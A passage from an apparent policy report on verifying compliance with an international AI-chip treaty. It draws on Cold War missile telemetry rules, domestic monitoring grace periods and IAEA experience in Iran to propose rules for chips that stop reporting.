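For Akhromeyev to be right, the American errors would have had to be large. If analysts had overestimated the SS-25 and underestimated the SS-13 by the same percentage, each error would need to be about 18 percent to make a permitted 5 percent difference look like 50 percent. Two errors that large in opposite directions are possible with an old missile and a heavily encrypted new one. Still, the American estimate was probably good enough to show that the SS-25 exceeded the limit, though less reliable on the size of the excess.

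President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress in January 1984 that Soviet encryption violated SALT II and that the SS-25 was a probable violation. His administration repeated the encryption finding in 1985, and by the end of that year it had dropped "probable" from its finding on the SS-25.

The United States argued that the Soviets had used encryption to hide the data needed to check the limits on new and modernised missiles. Officials said that the encryption was heaviest on the SS-25, the missile whose throw-weight was in dispute. According to the secret 1984 report that Gertz described, the United States had no "alternative, normally available sources of data" for the SS-24, the SS-25 and a new submarine-launched missile. If true, this comes close to proving that the encryption impeded verification. But outsiders could not check this claim, because the government would not describe the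 sources it did have.

The Soviet Union maintained that its encryption complied with SALT II. It could point out that the treaty explicitly permitted encryption and that the Americans refused to say which data they were missing. But its commissioner weakened this defence. He denied that the Soviets had concealed data from an SS-25 test, then added that the two sides "have no strict obligations" to follow an unratified treaty, which a government confident of its compliance would have had less reason to say.

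The American position also had a weakness. If the United States could measure the SS-25 well enough to declare it 50 percent over the SS-13, the encryption had not prevented verification. But the treaty used the word "impedes", which covers making verification harder as well as making it impossible. The same encryption might have concealed an excess of 8 percent.

Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator of SALT II, held the "subjective view" that the Soviets encrypted more telemetry once the United States made clear it would not ratify the treaty. The timing fits, since the Reagan administration took office in January 1981 and did not seek ratification. But the Soviets were also preparing to test new missiles, and so had more to hide. Both reasons may have contributed, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

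American diplomats warned the Soviets in the commission that telemetry encryption was a "serious obstacle" to new arms agreements. In 1986 Reagan cited the SS-25 and encryption when he announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits.

### START I's tapes and listed exceptions

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991, dropped SALT II's test of whether encryption impeded verification. Article X required the side conducting a flight test to broadcast its telemetry, and it generally banned any practice that denied the other side full access, including encryption, jamming, narrow-beam transmission and encapsulation (storing the data on board for later recovery). American officials had worried about encapsulation since at least 1979, when they told Robinson that the Soviets were developing a "tape bucket" that would parachute to earth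 with the recordings and leave nothing to intercept.

The treaty's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* lists the exceptions. A side may encrypt telemetry when it tests former or retired types of missile, and on up to two flight tests a year of one existing type that it must name to the other side. Even in those tests, it may encrypt only data about the missile's front section, and only after that section has separated from the rest. It may never encrypt data about how the warhead-dispensing mechanism or the missile's stages perform, which are the data an analyst can use to estimate throw-weight.

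This rule is much easier to apply than SALT II's. A side that encrypts three tests of its named missile in one year has broken the rule. The other side does not have to prove that it needed the data, so it does not have to reveal what its antennas can receive.

Another exception covers an unavoidable gap during atmospheric reentry, when hot, electrically charged gas surrounds the reentry vehicle and interferes with its radio signals. The protocol lets the testing side store measurements from this phase, but when possible it must broadcast everything measured before and after, along with some of the stored measurements once the signal returns.

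START I also required each side to hand over its telemetry. A joint commission amended the protocol to give the testing side 65 days after a flight to deliver tapes of everything the missile broadcast, plus any recovered tapes of stored data. The testing side must also explain how the data are formatted, identify the measurements that show acceleration and separation times, and provide its own calculation of the missile's acceleration, with at least five values per second.

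The 1991 text did not provide for all the work needed to make the tapes usable. Each country used its own recording equipment, so later agreements added detailed arrangements for delivering and installing playback machines, training the other side's staff and supplying spare parts. The United States gave Russia some of the equipment as a gesture of goodwill.

The protocol has two procedures for missing data. The testing side must identify, with every tape, any periods that are unrecorded or poorly recorded, and explain them "where possible". If the receiving side still finds a tape incomplete or unusable, it sends a notification, and the testing side has 30 days to explain the problem or, if it can, supply new copies.

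Under the first procedure, a state had to disclose gaps in its own data before anyone complained. It did not have to explain every gap, so a recorder failure with an unknown cause was not a breach, but omitting the gap from the summary was. The protocol did not presume that missing data hid a violation. It also did not limit the number of gaps, so a dishonest state could repeatedly blame its recorders. The other side's main protection was that it could still intercept the unencrypted broadcast and compare its own recording with the tape.

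New START, the successor treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept a much smaller exchange. It had no throw-weight limit, so its parties did not need telemetry to check compliance. They exchanged data on an equal number of launches, at most five a year for each side, and each chose which of its own launches to share. The treaty did not generally ban encryption. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The obligation to exchange telemetry ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026.

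### Applying the telemetry rules to chips

A chip treaty would face some of the same problems, but chip reports differ from missile telemetry in ways that affect which rules could be reused.

| | SALT II telemetry | START I tapes | Chip reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the other side gets the data | Intercepts them | Receives them within 65 days, and can also intercept the broadcast | Receives them at fixed intervals, perhaps every hour |
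| Whether missing data show intent | Yes, if the cause is encryption | Not if a recorder failed | Usually not |
| What outsiders can see anyway | The missile's launch and flight | The missile's launch and flight | Heat and power use, but not the type of work |
| Likely number of gaps | A few tests a year | A few tests a year | About 137 new faults a day for a million chips, at the 5% yearly rate assumed earlier |

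Under SALT II, it was easier to show that a state had encrypted telemetry deliberately than to show that the encryption impeded verification. The reverse is true for a silent chip. A missing report clearly impedes verification, because it was the evidence that the monitoring body was supposed to receive, but it is difficult to show that the state caused the silence on purpose. A rule that bans only deliberate denial, like the one Scher and colleagues borrowed for their draft, would therefore work worse for chips than it did for missiles.

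The problem of exposing intelligence would be smaller under a chip treaty. A monitoring body can prove from its own schedule that a report is missing, without disclosing what spy satellites can see. The problem would return if a state wanted to argue that a silent data centre had been training a forbidden model, because the state's best evidence might be secret. The treaty could reduce this risk by giving the monitoring body its own openly declared power meters and cameras, whose readings it could show to both sides.

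Such equipment would also protect against relying too heavily on one source. Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence expert at the Hoover Institution, told Gertz that the United States had built its technical monitoring systems without seriously considering how the Soviets might manipulate or frustrate them. The same criticism would apply to a treaty that relied on chip reports alone, because the monitored state controls the cables that carry them.

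START I is the better model for the reports themselves, because its parties owed each other data that could go missing by accident. A chip treaty could copy START I's duty to identify every gap and explain it where possible. But diplomats cannot exchange notes about 50,000 faults a year. Software at the data centre would have to list most gaps automatically and group those with the same cause, so that a single explanation could cover all the chips disconnected by one failed switch.

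START I's deadlines would be far too long for AI chips. A missile test lasts less than an hour, and a state needs years to turn a new missile into a deployed force, so waiting 65 days for a tape does little harm. In 65 days, the 10,000-chip data centre from the earlier examples could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 22 times the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

START I's listed exceptions would transfer more easily. States will want to keep some information about their data centres secret, such as the software that a military site runs. A treaty could let each state omit specified items from reports by a fixed number of named sites, but require every report to include the count of operations performed. START I similarly allowed some encryption, but never of data about a missile's stages. The monitoring body could then check compliance by counting the sites that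 omit items and comparing the omissions with the permitted list.

START I also required a trial before the treaty took effect. Each party had 120 days from signature to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment and to supply a sample of the data needed to interpret the tapes. A similar trial for chips would show whether the reporting worked. It would also give the monitoring body a first measurement of how often chips stop reporting when there is no violation, provided that states did not stage extra failures to inflate the rate.

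## Allowing time for repair

START I gave a state 30 days to explain a faulty tape. Domestic regulators make similar allowances for the monitoring devices they require, because devices break and most users are honest. The rules for fishing vessels, trucks, drones and power stations show what a grace period has to contain and how it affects an operator's incentive to make repairs. None of these regulators faces a hostile government, and a truck that stops reporting for a few days can do far less harm than a large data centre. For chips, the safe length of the period depends mostly on how many have stopped reporting.

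### Fishing vessels

Fishing vessels from the European Union carry a device that sends their position to a monitoring centre in their home country. The EU's technical rules, published on EUR-Lex, require a position at least every two hours and, from 10 July 2027, every 30 minutes in most cases. The vessel's master may not switch the device off at sea or interrupt its power.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since 10 January 2026, sets rules for when a vessel's tracking device fails. A master who notices a fault or is alerted to one must report the vessel's position by other means at least every four hours. If the monitoring centre receives no data for 12 consecutive hours, it must contact the master without delay. A master who misses the manual reports must either send them immediately or return to port. After a failure,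 the vessel may not leave port until its home country's authorities confirm that the device works. They can let it leave sooner to reach a repairer or, in exceptional cases, when the repair takes too long.

A broken device therefore causes the crew little trouble during the current voyage, but it can keep the boat in port afterwards. The master can finish the trip but has good reason to arrange a repair before landing. However, the master also reports the manual positions, and could lie about fishing in a closed area.

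If a vessel's data go missing in this way more than three times in a calendar year, the regulation also requires its home country to have the device thoroughly checked and to investigate whether anyone tampered with it. Because the count restarts every January, the data could go missing three times in December and three times in January without triggering the check.

International fisheries bodies have had to work through governments, as a chip treaty would. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission's *CMM 2011-02 9a VMS SSPs 5.4* records a procedure that the commission used from 2013 to 2015. When two consecutive position reports from a vessel failed to arrive, the commission's secretariat first tried to restore contact. If that failed, it notified the vessel's government, which had to order the master to report manually every six hours.

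### Trucks

Most American long-distance truck drivers must use an electronic logging device (ELD), which records their driving time so that inspectors can check it against the legal limits. *ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022), guidance from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, treats a power failure as a malfunction once it causes a total of 30 minutes of driving without a working device in 24 hours, so several short gaps can add up to a malfunction.

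Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the driver must notify the trucking company in writing within 24 hours, reconstruct any missing records for that day and the previous seven, and keep a paper log until the device works again. The company must fix the device within eight days of discovering the malfunction or hearing about it from the driver, whichever comes first. If the company needs longer, it must ask the regulator within five days of the driver's notice, giving the device's serial number, the date and place of the failure, and an account of its repair efforts.

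The company counts as complying while a valid request is pending, and the regulation sets no deadline for the regulator to decide. That may be harmless for trucks, but it would be dangerous in a treaty run by two rival governments, because one could delay a decision while its chips kept running.

If the eight days run out without a repair or an extension, inspectors treat the driver as having no logbook, according to Overdrive's *Out-of-service conditions related to ELDs*. They can then order the driver off the road without having to show that the driver exceeded the driving limits. Heavy Duty Trucking gives the length of the order as 10 hours.

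The company loses almost nothing for the first eight days, and after that only if an inspector stops the truck. The deadline still gives it a reason to prepare. Overdrive's *Details on out-of-service conditions related to ELDs, come December 18* suggests asking suppliers whether they keep enough devices in stock to replace a broken one within eight days. The allowance does not cover tampering. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, whose criteria roadside inspectors follow, added a separate ground for taking drivers off the road when tampering makes it impossible to determine what happened (CVSA, 2026).

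The regulator allows much more time when a whole device model proves inadequate. On 30 December 2025 it withdrew approval from five models. FMCSA's *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (2025) told companies to switch immediately to paper logs or logging software and gave them 60 days to install approved devices. CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) counted 79 such withdrawals between January 2025 and May 2026.

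### Drones

American rules give drone pilots almost no grace period. Under eCFR's *Operating Requirement*, most drones that need registration must broadcast identifying information from take-off to shutdown. If the broadcast stops, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. The main exceptions are authorised research flights and flights within the pilot's sight in areas that the Federal Aviation Administration recognises.

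Some drones have software that enforces part of the rule. Auterion, which makes drone software, describes a compliance test in which the tester introduces a fault in the identification system and checks that the drone will not take off.

The owner cannot use the drone normally until it is fixed, so the more they want to fly it, the more reason they have to repair it. The regulator does not need to set a repair deadline, because a drone on the ground does no harm. This strict rule is acceptable because landing a drone is quick and seldom causes much loss, whereas stopping a data centre that serves hospitals would cause far more.

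### Power stations

The power-station rules, in Part 75 of the US environmental regulations, let a plant keep running for as long as its monitor is broken, but the owner must report a substitute value for each hour of missing data. These values are less favourable to the owner for longer gaps and for monitors with worse records. Plants need allowances to cover their sulphur dioxide under US emissions trading, so a higher substitute value costs the owner money.

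eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives the sulphur dioxide values shown in the table below. The last column applies them to a 30-hour gap at an invented plant. Its monitor read 200 parts per million just before and after the gap. Over the previous 720 valid hours, 90% of its readings were at or below 260, 95% were at or below 290, and the highest was 350. The most its fuel could produce is 1,000.

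| Monitor's availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Value for the 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of recent readings, or that average if higher | 260 |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | 95th percentile, or that average if higher | 290 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading | 350 |
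| Below 80% | Maximum potential value | Maximum potential value | 1,000 |

With a good past record, the owner of this plant would pay nothing extra for a 24-hour gap. The higher value applies to every hour of a longer gap, so a 25th hour would raise the charge for the whole period by 30%, which gives the repair crew a clear reason to finish within 24 hours.

The past record matters because availability normally covers the plant's previous 8,760 operating hours, according to eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. That is a full year for a plant that never stops. An owner who is missing data for more than 438 of those hours falls below 95%, whether from one long outage or hundreds of short ones. Unlike the fishing rule's count of gaps, this total does not restart in January.

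Hours recorded by a certified backup monitor count as available, which rewards owners for installing one. A plant with pollution controls may also use a less severe value in the bottom two rows if it can show that the controls worked during the gap.

The averages in the top two rows would be unsafe for chips. They rely on a plant behaving much the same during the gap as just before and after it, but a data centre can do approved work at 9 p.m., train a forbidden model overnight and return to approved work by morning. A chip rule equivalent to the bottom row would be safer, because it would count every unexplained hour as forbidden work at full speed.

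The four rules differ most in when a delay starts to cost the operator.

| Rule | What replaces the missing data | When delay becomes costly |
|---|---|---|
| EU fishing vessels | The master's position reports every 4 hours | At the next departure from port |
| US trucks | The driver's paper log | After 8 days, if an inspector stops the truck |
| US drones | Nothing | At once |
| US power stations | Substitute values | After 24 hours with a good record, 8 hours with a fair one, or at once with a poor one |

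### The parts of a grace period for chips

The repair period should start at a chip's last valid report, because forbidden work could have begun immediately afterwards. The trucking rule starts the period only when the company learns of the fault, which rewards companies for not checking. A monitoring body would not have this problem, since it would know from its own schedule when a report was missing. Reports would have to be frequent, however, because if a site reported once a day, nearly 24 hours could pass before anyone noticed a problem.

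The state should have to notify the monitoring body within hours. The notice could be modeled on the trucking extension request and include the chips' serial numbers, the time and place of the failure, the suspected cause and the planned repair. The state should also report whether the chips are still computing. For a site with many small faults, software could send most of these notices automatically.

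Operators will sometimes stop a chip's reporting deliberately for legitimate reasons. The European Union's *EU Report on the implementation of IATTC Resolution C-23-11* describes an exception that lets the master of a larger fishing vessel switch off its second tracking system if the crew's safety is in imminent danger. The master must report doing so and switch the system on again once the danger has passed. A data centre under cyberattack might similarly need to cut its outside connections, and a treaty could allow this if the state gave notice at once and accepted other monitoring.

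The monitoring body would need duties too. The same EU report says that fisheries monitoring centres must be able to process data automatically at all hours and must have backup procedures in case their own systems fail. When the 10,000 chips in the earlier example stop reporting at 10 p.m. on a Friday, someone has to be on duty to receive the notice and decide whether to send an inspector.

Substitute monitoring is the hardest part to adapt. Fishing and trucking regulators accept the operator's own reports for a while, but a rival government would not accept a state's assurance that chips that had stopped reporting were idle. It would want cameras, or meters on the power and network cables, that report over a separate route. The parties would have to install this equipment before any chip stopped reporting, because installing it during an emergency would take too long.

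Operators should be free to make most repairs themselves. Replacing a switch, restarting a server or renewing a certificate does not require anyone to touch the chip's security hardware. A treaty could, however, require official approval to remove a chip, as the EU does when vessel owners want to remove a tracking device. The operator would register the replacement before switching it on and keep the old chip under seal for inspection. A fleet of a million chips is expected to have 137 faults a day, too many for inspectors to attend each one, so they would have to rely on cameras and numbered seals for most of them.

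Replacement chips might also be hard to get, especially for a country subject to export controls. The parties could agree in advance to keep registered spares at each large site. Without them, an honest state could miss its repair deadline because a rival had delayed a shipment.

A single valid report should not reset the grace period, because chips could then report once a day and stay silent for the other 23 hours. The period could end once the chips had reported without interruption for, say, a week and the monitoring body had confirmed the repair. A vessel similarly has to wait for official confirmation before it sails.

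If the time for repair runs out, the fishing and trucking rules require the operator to stop, without any finding that it broke the limits on fishing or driving. A treaty could likewise require the state to switch off chips that have stopped reporting. Whatever the consequence is, it needs to be automatic so that neither the United States nor China can veto it.

### How long silent chips need to reach a training limit

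The earlier calculation for licence lifetimes, turned around, gives a safe length for the grace period. If all the silent chips work on one forbidden training run, the time they need to reach the treaty's limit is

T = C ÷ (n × f),

where C is the limit in operations, n is the number of silent chips and f is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second.

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, C is 10²⁴ operations for a new model and 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, so f is about 10¹⁵.

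| Silent H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 72 days |
| 100 | 116 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |

The limit of 10²⁴ equals about 278,000 unreported chip-hours in every row of the table. A 72-hour grace period for 10,000 chips would allow 720,000 chip-hours, 2.6 times the limit. If the grace period were the eight days allowed for truck repairs, only a silent group of about 1,400 chips or fewer would stay below the limit.

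The lower limit may matter more in practice. A state that already has capable models would have little reason to train a new one from scratch, and 10,000 chips could reach 10²³ operations before missing three hourly reports.

Small faults are much less urgent. A single server with eight silent chips, half the number that the draft allows in an unmonitored cluster, would need almost four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Security does not require a quick repair unless other silent servers are on the same fast network. In that case, the monitoring body should count them together.

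The grace period has to be shorter than T because the monitoring body also needs time to act. Suppose the treaty lets silent chips use at most half of T, and inspectors need 12 hours to arrive. The grace period, counted from the last valid report, would then be 57 days for 100 chips, about 5 days for 1,000 chips, and only 2 hours for 10,000 chips. Above about 11,600 chips, or about 1,160 with the lower limit, no time would be left. The treaty could also cap the grace period at a week or two, because most repairs should not take 57 days.

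This creates a conflict, because large outages can also take the longest to repair. The trucking regulator allows 60 days instead of eight when it withdraws a whole model of device, since companies may need to replace many at once. If a security flaw made every chip of one type unable to report reliably, an honest state might need months to fix them, but the formula would allow it only minutes.

A treaty can resolve the conflict by setting separate time limits for repair and for running chips unobserved. An operator could have months to make repairs as long as the chips were off or under substitute monitoring, but a large site would have to stop running chips unobserved within hours. The drone rule works this way, since the pilot has to land promptly but can repair the drone whenever convenient. A data centre could save the state of its current jobs and then pause the chips that have stopped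 reporting. Pausing would be expensive for an honest operator with a cut cable, so the operator would have a strong reason to install backup connections and independent meters beforehand.

### Assumptions behind the formula

The figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is close to an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training is slower, and at the 400 trillion operations per second used in earlier examples, all the times in the table would be 2.5 times longer. The higher figure is still sensible for setting deadlines, because H100s can calculate about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, and the draft counts operations in the format used if that gives a higher total. A training run at half the chip's top 8-bit speed would therefore count as about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Newer chips are faster, so n should count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.

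The formula also assumes that the run starts from zero. Suppose the monitoring body had approved a run that was 80% of the way to the limit of 10²⁴ operations when its 10,000 chips stopped reporting. The chips would need less than six hours to reach the limit. The state could also copy a partly trained model from another site, so checking the chips' last reported work would not be enough.

Scher and colleagues describe the limits in their draft as best guesses and say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations instead, 10,000 chips would need 116 days to reach it, and an ordinary grace period of several days would be safe.

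Better algorithms, by contrast, would reduce the time silent chips need to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a given amount of computation become more capable over time as algorithms and data improve. If the computation needed for a dangerous model halved every year, after three years a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take an eighth as many. The 278,000 chip-hours would fall to about 35,000, and 10,000 silent chips would need 3.5 hours instead of 28. The draft would restrict research into better algorithms and allow the parties to change the limits. A treaty should tie the grace period to the current limit, so that lowering the limit automatically shortens the grace period.

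Finally, the formula covers only training. Silent chips could also run an existing model for a forbidden purpose, such as banned AI research, and might do harm long before they reached a training limit.

### Adding up short gaps

A deadline for each reporting gap would not be enough, because developers can save a training run and resume it later. If 10,000 chips stopped reporting for 20 hours each month, they would always meet a 24-hour deadline, but after a year they would have accumulated 2.4 million unreported chip-hours, almost nine times the amount needed for 10²⁴ operations.

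A treaty could instead give each site a budget of unreported chip-hours. Each silent chip would use one chip-hour per hour, and the total would cover the previous 12 months, like the availability figure for power-station monitors. The monitoring body might inspect the site once the site had used a quarter of the 278,000 chip-hours, and require silent chips to stop once it had used half. If all 10,000 chips went silent at a site with an unused budget, the site would reach these points after about 7 and 14 hours. If 100 chips went silent, it would take about 29 and 58 days. Larger outages would therefore have shorter grace periods, and the treaty would not need a separate deadline for each size.

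Ordinary faults would count against the budget. If 5% of chips fail each year and stop reporting for three days, as in the earlier example, a 10,000-chip site loses 36,000 chip-hours a year, or 13% of the budget. Even without any violation, a 100,000-chip site loses 360,000, which is more than the whole budget.

Giving large sites a larger budget would also give them more room to cheat. A better solution is to stop counting a chip against the budget once the monitoring body can confirm that it is off. For example, the operator could unplug the chip in front of a camera and seal it. Power stations get similar credit when they can show that their pollution controls were working. If operators sealed each faulty chip within six hours, the 100,000-chip site would use only 30,000 chip-hours of its budget a year. Operators would then have a reason to disconnect faulty chips quickly, even if repairs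 took weeks.

Separate budgets for each site leave another gap. A state with 100 sites could train a model at one site until it had used half that site's budget, then copy the model to the next. Together, the sites could supply 13.9 million chip-hours, 50 times the limit. The monitoring body would therefore have to look for large outages that follow one another at different sites, as well as outages that happen together.

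A single national budget would catch this relay, but it could also penalise honest states. If each of 100 sites with 10,000 chips had three complete four-hour outages a year, the country would lose 12 million chip-hours of reports, or 43 times the limit. The Delta supercomputer had slightly more than three system-wide outages a year, so three is plausible. The relay and these honest outages would look almost the same in the count of missing reports, so the monitoring body would need meters or cameras to tell whether the chips had been working.

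## Rebuilding the record after a silence

When reports resume after an outage, the monitoring body does not know what the chips did during it. It can often find out if other records survived, and the default rule then has to hold only until someone has checked those records. A chip with a broken network link can keep writing reports it cannot send, while meters and cameras in the building record the same hours. But some faults destroy these records too. Nuclear inspectors in Iran and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban have had to decide what to conclude when data were late or never came.

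### Records kept on the chip

The simplest way to replace missing reports is to send them late. During a network failure, the chip would measure itself every hour as usual, sign each result and store it. Each entry would include a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) of the previous entry. If an operator deleted the entry for 3 a.m. on Saturday, the hash in the 4 a.m. entry would no longer match the entry before it. The monitoring body would receive 60 linked entries per chip on Monday morning from the 10,000-chip data centre that was silent for 60 hours.

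Stored entries are weaker evidence than live reports because the monitoring body cannot send the chip a fresh nonce while the cable is cut. If the last report before the silence came on Friday and the first one after it came on Monday, the monitoring body can tell that the chip signed the whole chain of entries between those two reports, but it cannot date each entry without a reliable clock inside the chip's protected hardware.

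A log of firmware versions would not show what the chips had computed. Petrie and Aarne describe a fuller log, based on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit. The system takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and stores their hashes in secure hardware. An auditor can later ask the developer for the full snapshots, check them against the hashes, and ask for the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. The developer cannot invent a harmless history later, because the hashes already fix what was in memory.

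The hashes take up little space, but the operator has to keep the snapshots until the auditor chooses which to examine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so hourly snapshots of 10,000 chips over 60 hours would fill 48 petabytes. Taking snapshots of only one chip in a hundred, chosen at random each hour, would reduce the total to 480 terabytes, which a large data centre could store.

A cut cable leaves these logs intact. If a chip dies, however, its log may be lost, and a faulty update can stop the logging software on every chip at once. Storing the log elsewhere in the server does not always help. The firmware bug that made storage drives read-only at Meta would have prevented writing to any log kept on those drives.

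A chip could record how much work it does during a silence with a counter that cannot run backwards, which needs almost no storage. Some devices already compare a firmware's version number with one in secure memory and refuse to load old versions, a feature that Petrie and Aarne call rollback protection. A chip could keep a running count of its operations in similar memory. If it stopped reporting on Friday and resumed on Monday, the monitoring body would subtract Friday's count from Monday's to find how much work the chip had done in between.

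The silent site could have performed about 9 × 10²³ operations over the weekend. If the counters rose by only 1% of that, the site could not have reached even the lower limit of 10²³ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If they rose by 90%, the chips were busy, but the count does not show what they were computing, so it cannot clear the site.

Memory that keeps its contents without power can wear out if the chip writes to it constantly, so the chip might save its count of work done only once a minute. An operator could then cut the power every 59 seconds and erase most of the count. To prevent this, the chip could add a full minute of work at top speed to its count after every restart.

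Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips also log when they power on and off, and that owners explain any powered-off periods to visiting inspectors. A chip without power cannot train a model, but someone may prefer to open its enclosure while the power is off. A record of 60 hours without power is therefore evidence against a forbidden training run, but it does not rule out tampering. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery to keep the tamper sensors working when outside power fails. If the battery ran out, the sensors would stop and the record of the power cut might be incomplete.

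Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any chip that misses one. They want to prevent an owner from returning a chip to normal use after it has detected an intrusion and erased its secrets. A chip treaty could likewise require a check for tampering before anyone trusts new reports from a chip that went silent.

With 10,000 silent chips, inspectors would have to work from a sample. If someone had tampered with 100 of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering, and Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some older tamper-evident seals.

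### Meters, network taps and cameras

Equipment outside the chips, such as a power meter, can survive faults that destroy the chips' own records. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. At 10 megawatts, the silent site would use 600 megawatt-hours over the weekend. If the meter recorded only 60, the chips probably did at most about a tenth of the work they could have done. The estimate needs a margin of error because chips can use less energy per operation when they run slowly.

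Power readings alone do not identify what the chips were computing, but Scher and Thiergart think they might if the monitors had temporary access to the code. The monitors could then record the power use of known jobs on the same machines and compare it with the readings from the gap.

The meter needs a battery and its own storage, so that a power cut or network failure does not stop it. It also has to measure electricity from backup generators. Otherwise the operator could disconnect the site from the grid and run the chips on unmetered power.

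A network tap copies the data that chips exchange. Baker and colleagues propose using devices vetted by both sides to compare this traffic with the work the operator declared. The tap would sit inside the building, so a cut in the outside connection would not affect it. A failed internal switch might stop the tap, but it would also disrupt any training run that used the switch. Baker and colleagues say that both the taps and the method for analysing their data still need research.

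Cameras can show that nobody opened a rack or removed chips. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant cameras installed by a trusted party and placed so that the video reveals nothing about the computations. The video therefore cannot show what the chips were doing. Fires, power cuts and full memory cards can destroy or interrupt the footage.

### Rerunning declared work

If the chips were busy during the silence, the state has to show that the work was allowed. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the other side checks parts of it by rerunning the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The state then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

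Suppose the state says that 540,000 of the weekend's 600,000 chip-hours went on approved work, and the counters show that the chips were idle for 45,000. That leaves 15,000 chip-hours unaccounted for. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the high speed used earlier to set deadlines, the chips could have performed 5.4 × 10²² operations, about half the lower limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The state can therefore leave some hours unexplained and stay below that limit, provided they total less than about 27,800 chip-hours, which is less than 5% of the weekend's total, and there were no earlier gaps.

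The monitoring body needs to rerun only a random sample of the declared work. If the work consists of 1,000 equal pieces and the state invented 50 of them to hide forbidden training, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. Rerunning those 60 would take 1,000 H100s about 32 hours.

A matching result shows that the declared code and data produce the declared output, but not that the silent chips did the work that weekend, since the state could have run the job last month or on other machines. The monitoring body needs the stored hashes to link the work to those chips and hours. The method also fails if the operator has lost the code, the data or the snapshots, or if the state refuses to let them leave a military site.

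A state could also exaggerate how long its approved work took. If it had padded every job in the example by 10%, about 49,000 of the declared 540,000 chip-hours would have been free for forbidden work, about 1.8 times the amount needed to reach the lower limit. Every rerun would still match, so to catch this the monitoring body would have to know how fast each job should run on that equipment. Baker and colleagues list such estimates as an open research problem, along with tests for code and data designed to deceive the rerun.

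### Why two independent channels help

| Record | What it can show | What can also destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log on the chip | The chip's software and, with snapshots, its work | Dead chip, failed storage, faulty logging software |
| Operation counter | How much work the chip did | Dead or destroyed chip |
| Power-on and power-off record | When the chip had power | Flat battery, dead chip |
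| Power meter | How much electricity the site used | Power cut without a battery, full storage |
| Network tap | How the chips exchanged data | Failed switch or power supply |
| Camera | Whether anyone opened or moved equipment | Fire, power cut, full storage |
| Rerun of declared work | Whether code and data give the declared result | Loss of the code, data or snapshots |

As with backup reporting routes, two records help most when no single fault can destroy both. If a chip log and a power meter each fail in 5% of silences, and the failures are unrelated, the site loses both in one silence in 400. But if a shared power supply fails in 2% of silences and destroys both records, the site loses both about eight times as often. The meter should therefore have its own battery, storage and connection to the monitoring body.

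Independent records also make deception harder because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an attacker would have to falsify every source to avoid detection. If the counters show that the chips were idle but the meter shows full power use, one of the two is wrong, and inspectors know to examine both. If all the equipment fails, the monitoring body can still interview the engineers who were on duty. Baker and colleagues treat interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work as three separate layers of verification, though all three depend on how well the people involved keep a secret.

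### Stored camera data in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, tried to use stored recordings to cover a gap in its monitoring of Iran. Under the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, the agency had installed more cameras and measuring devices than Iran's basic safeguards agreement required. Iran stopped applying the extra measures on 23 February 2021 but agreed that the equipment could keep running, with the data kept under seal in Iran. According to the IAEA (2022), this was meant to let inspectors recover continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened to material or equipment, if Iran returned to the 2015 agreement.

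Iran extended the arrangement on 24 May 2021, but it lapsed a month later. Inspectors normally serviced the equipment every three months, and SpaceWar quoted a diplomatic source who doubted that all of it was still working by September. According to Crisis Group, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently fallen much further.

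In June 2021, apparent sabotage hit a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed all four of the IAEA's cameras there. When inspectors saw them on 4 September, one was destroyed, another was severely damaged and two appeared intact, Bloomberg (2021) reported. The destroyed camera's data storage was missing from the debris. The inspectors could not tell whether the data from the other three were recoverable, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*.

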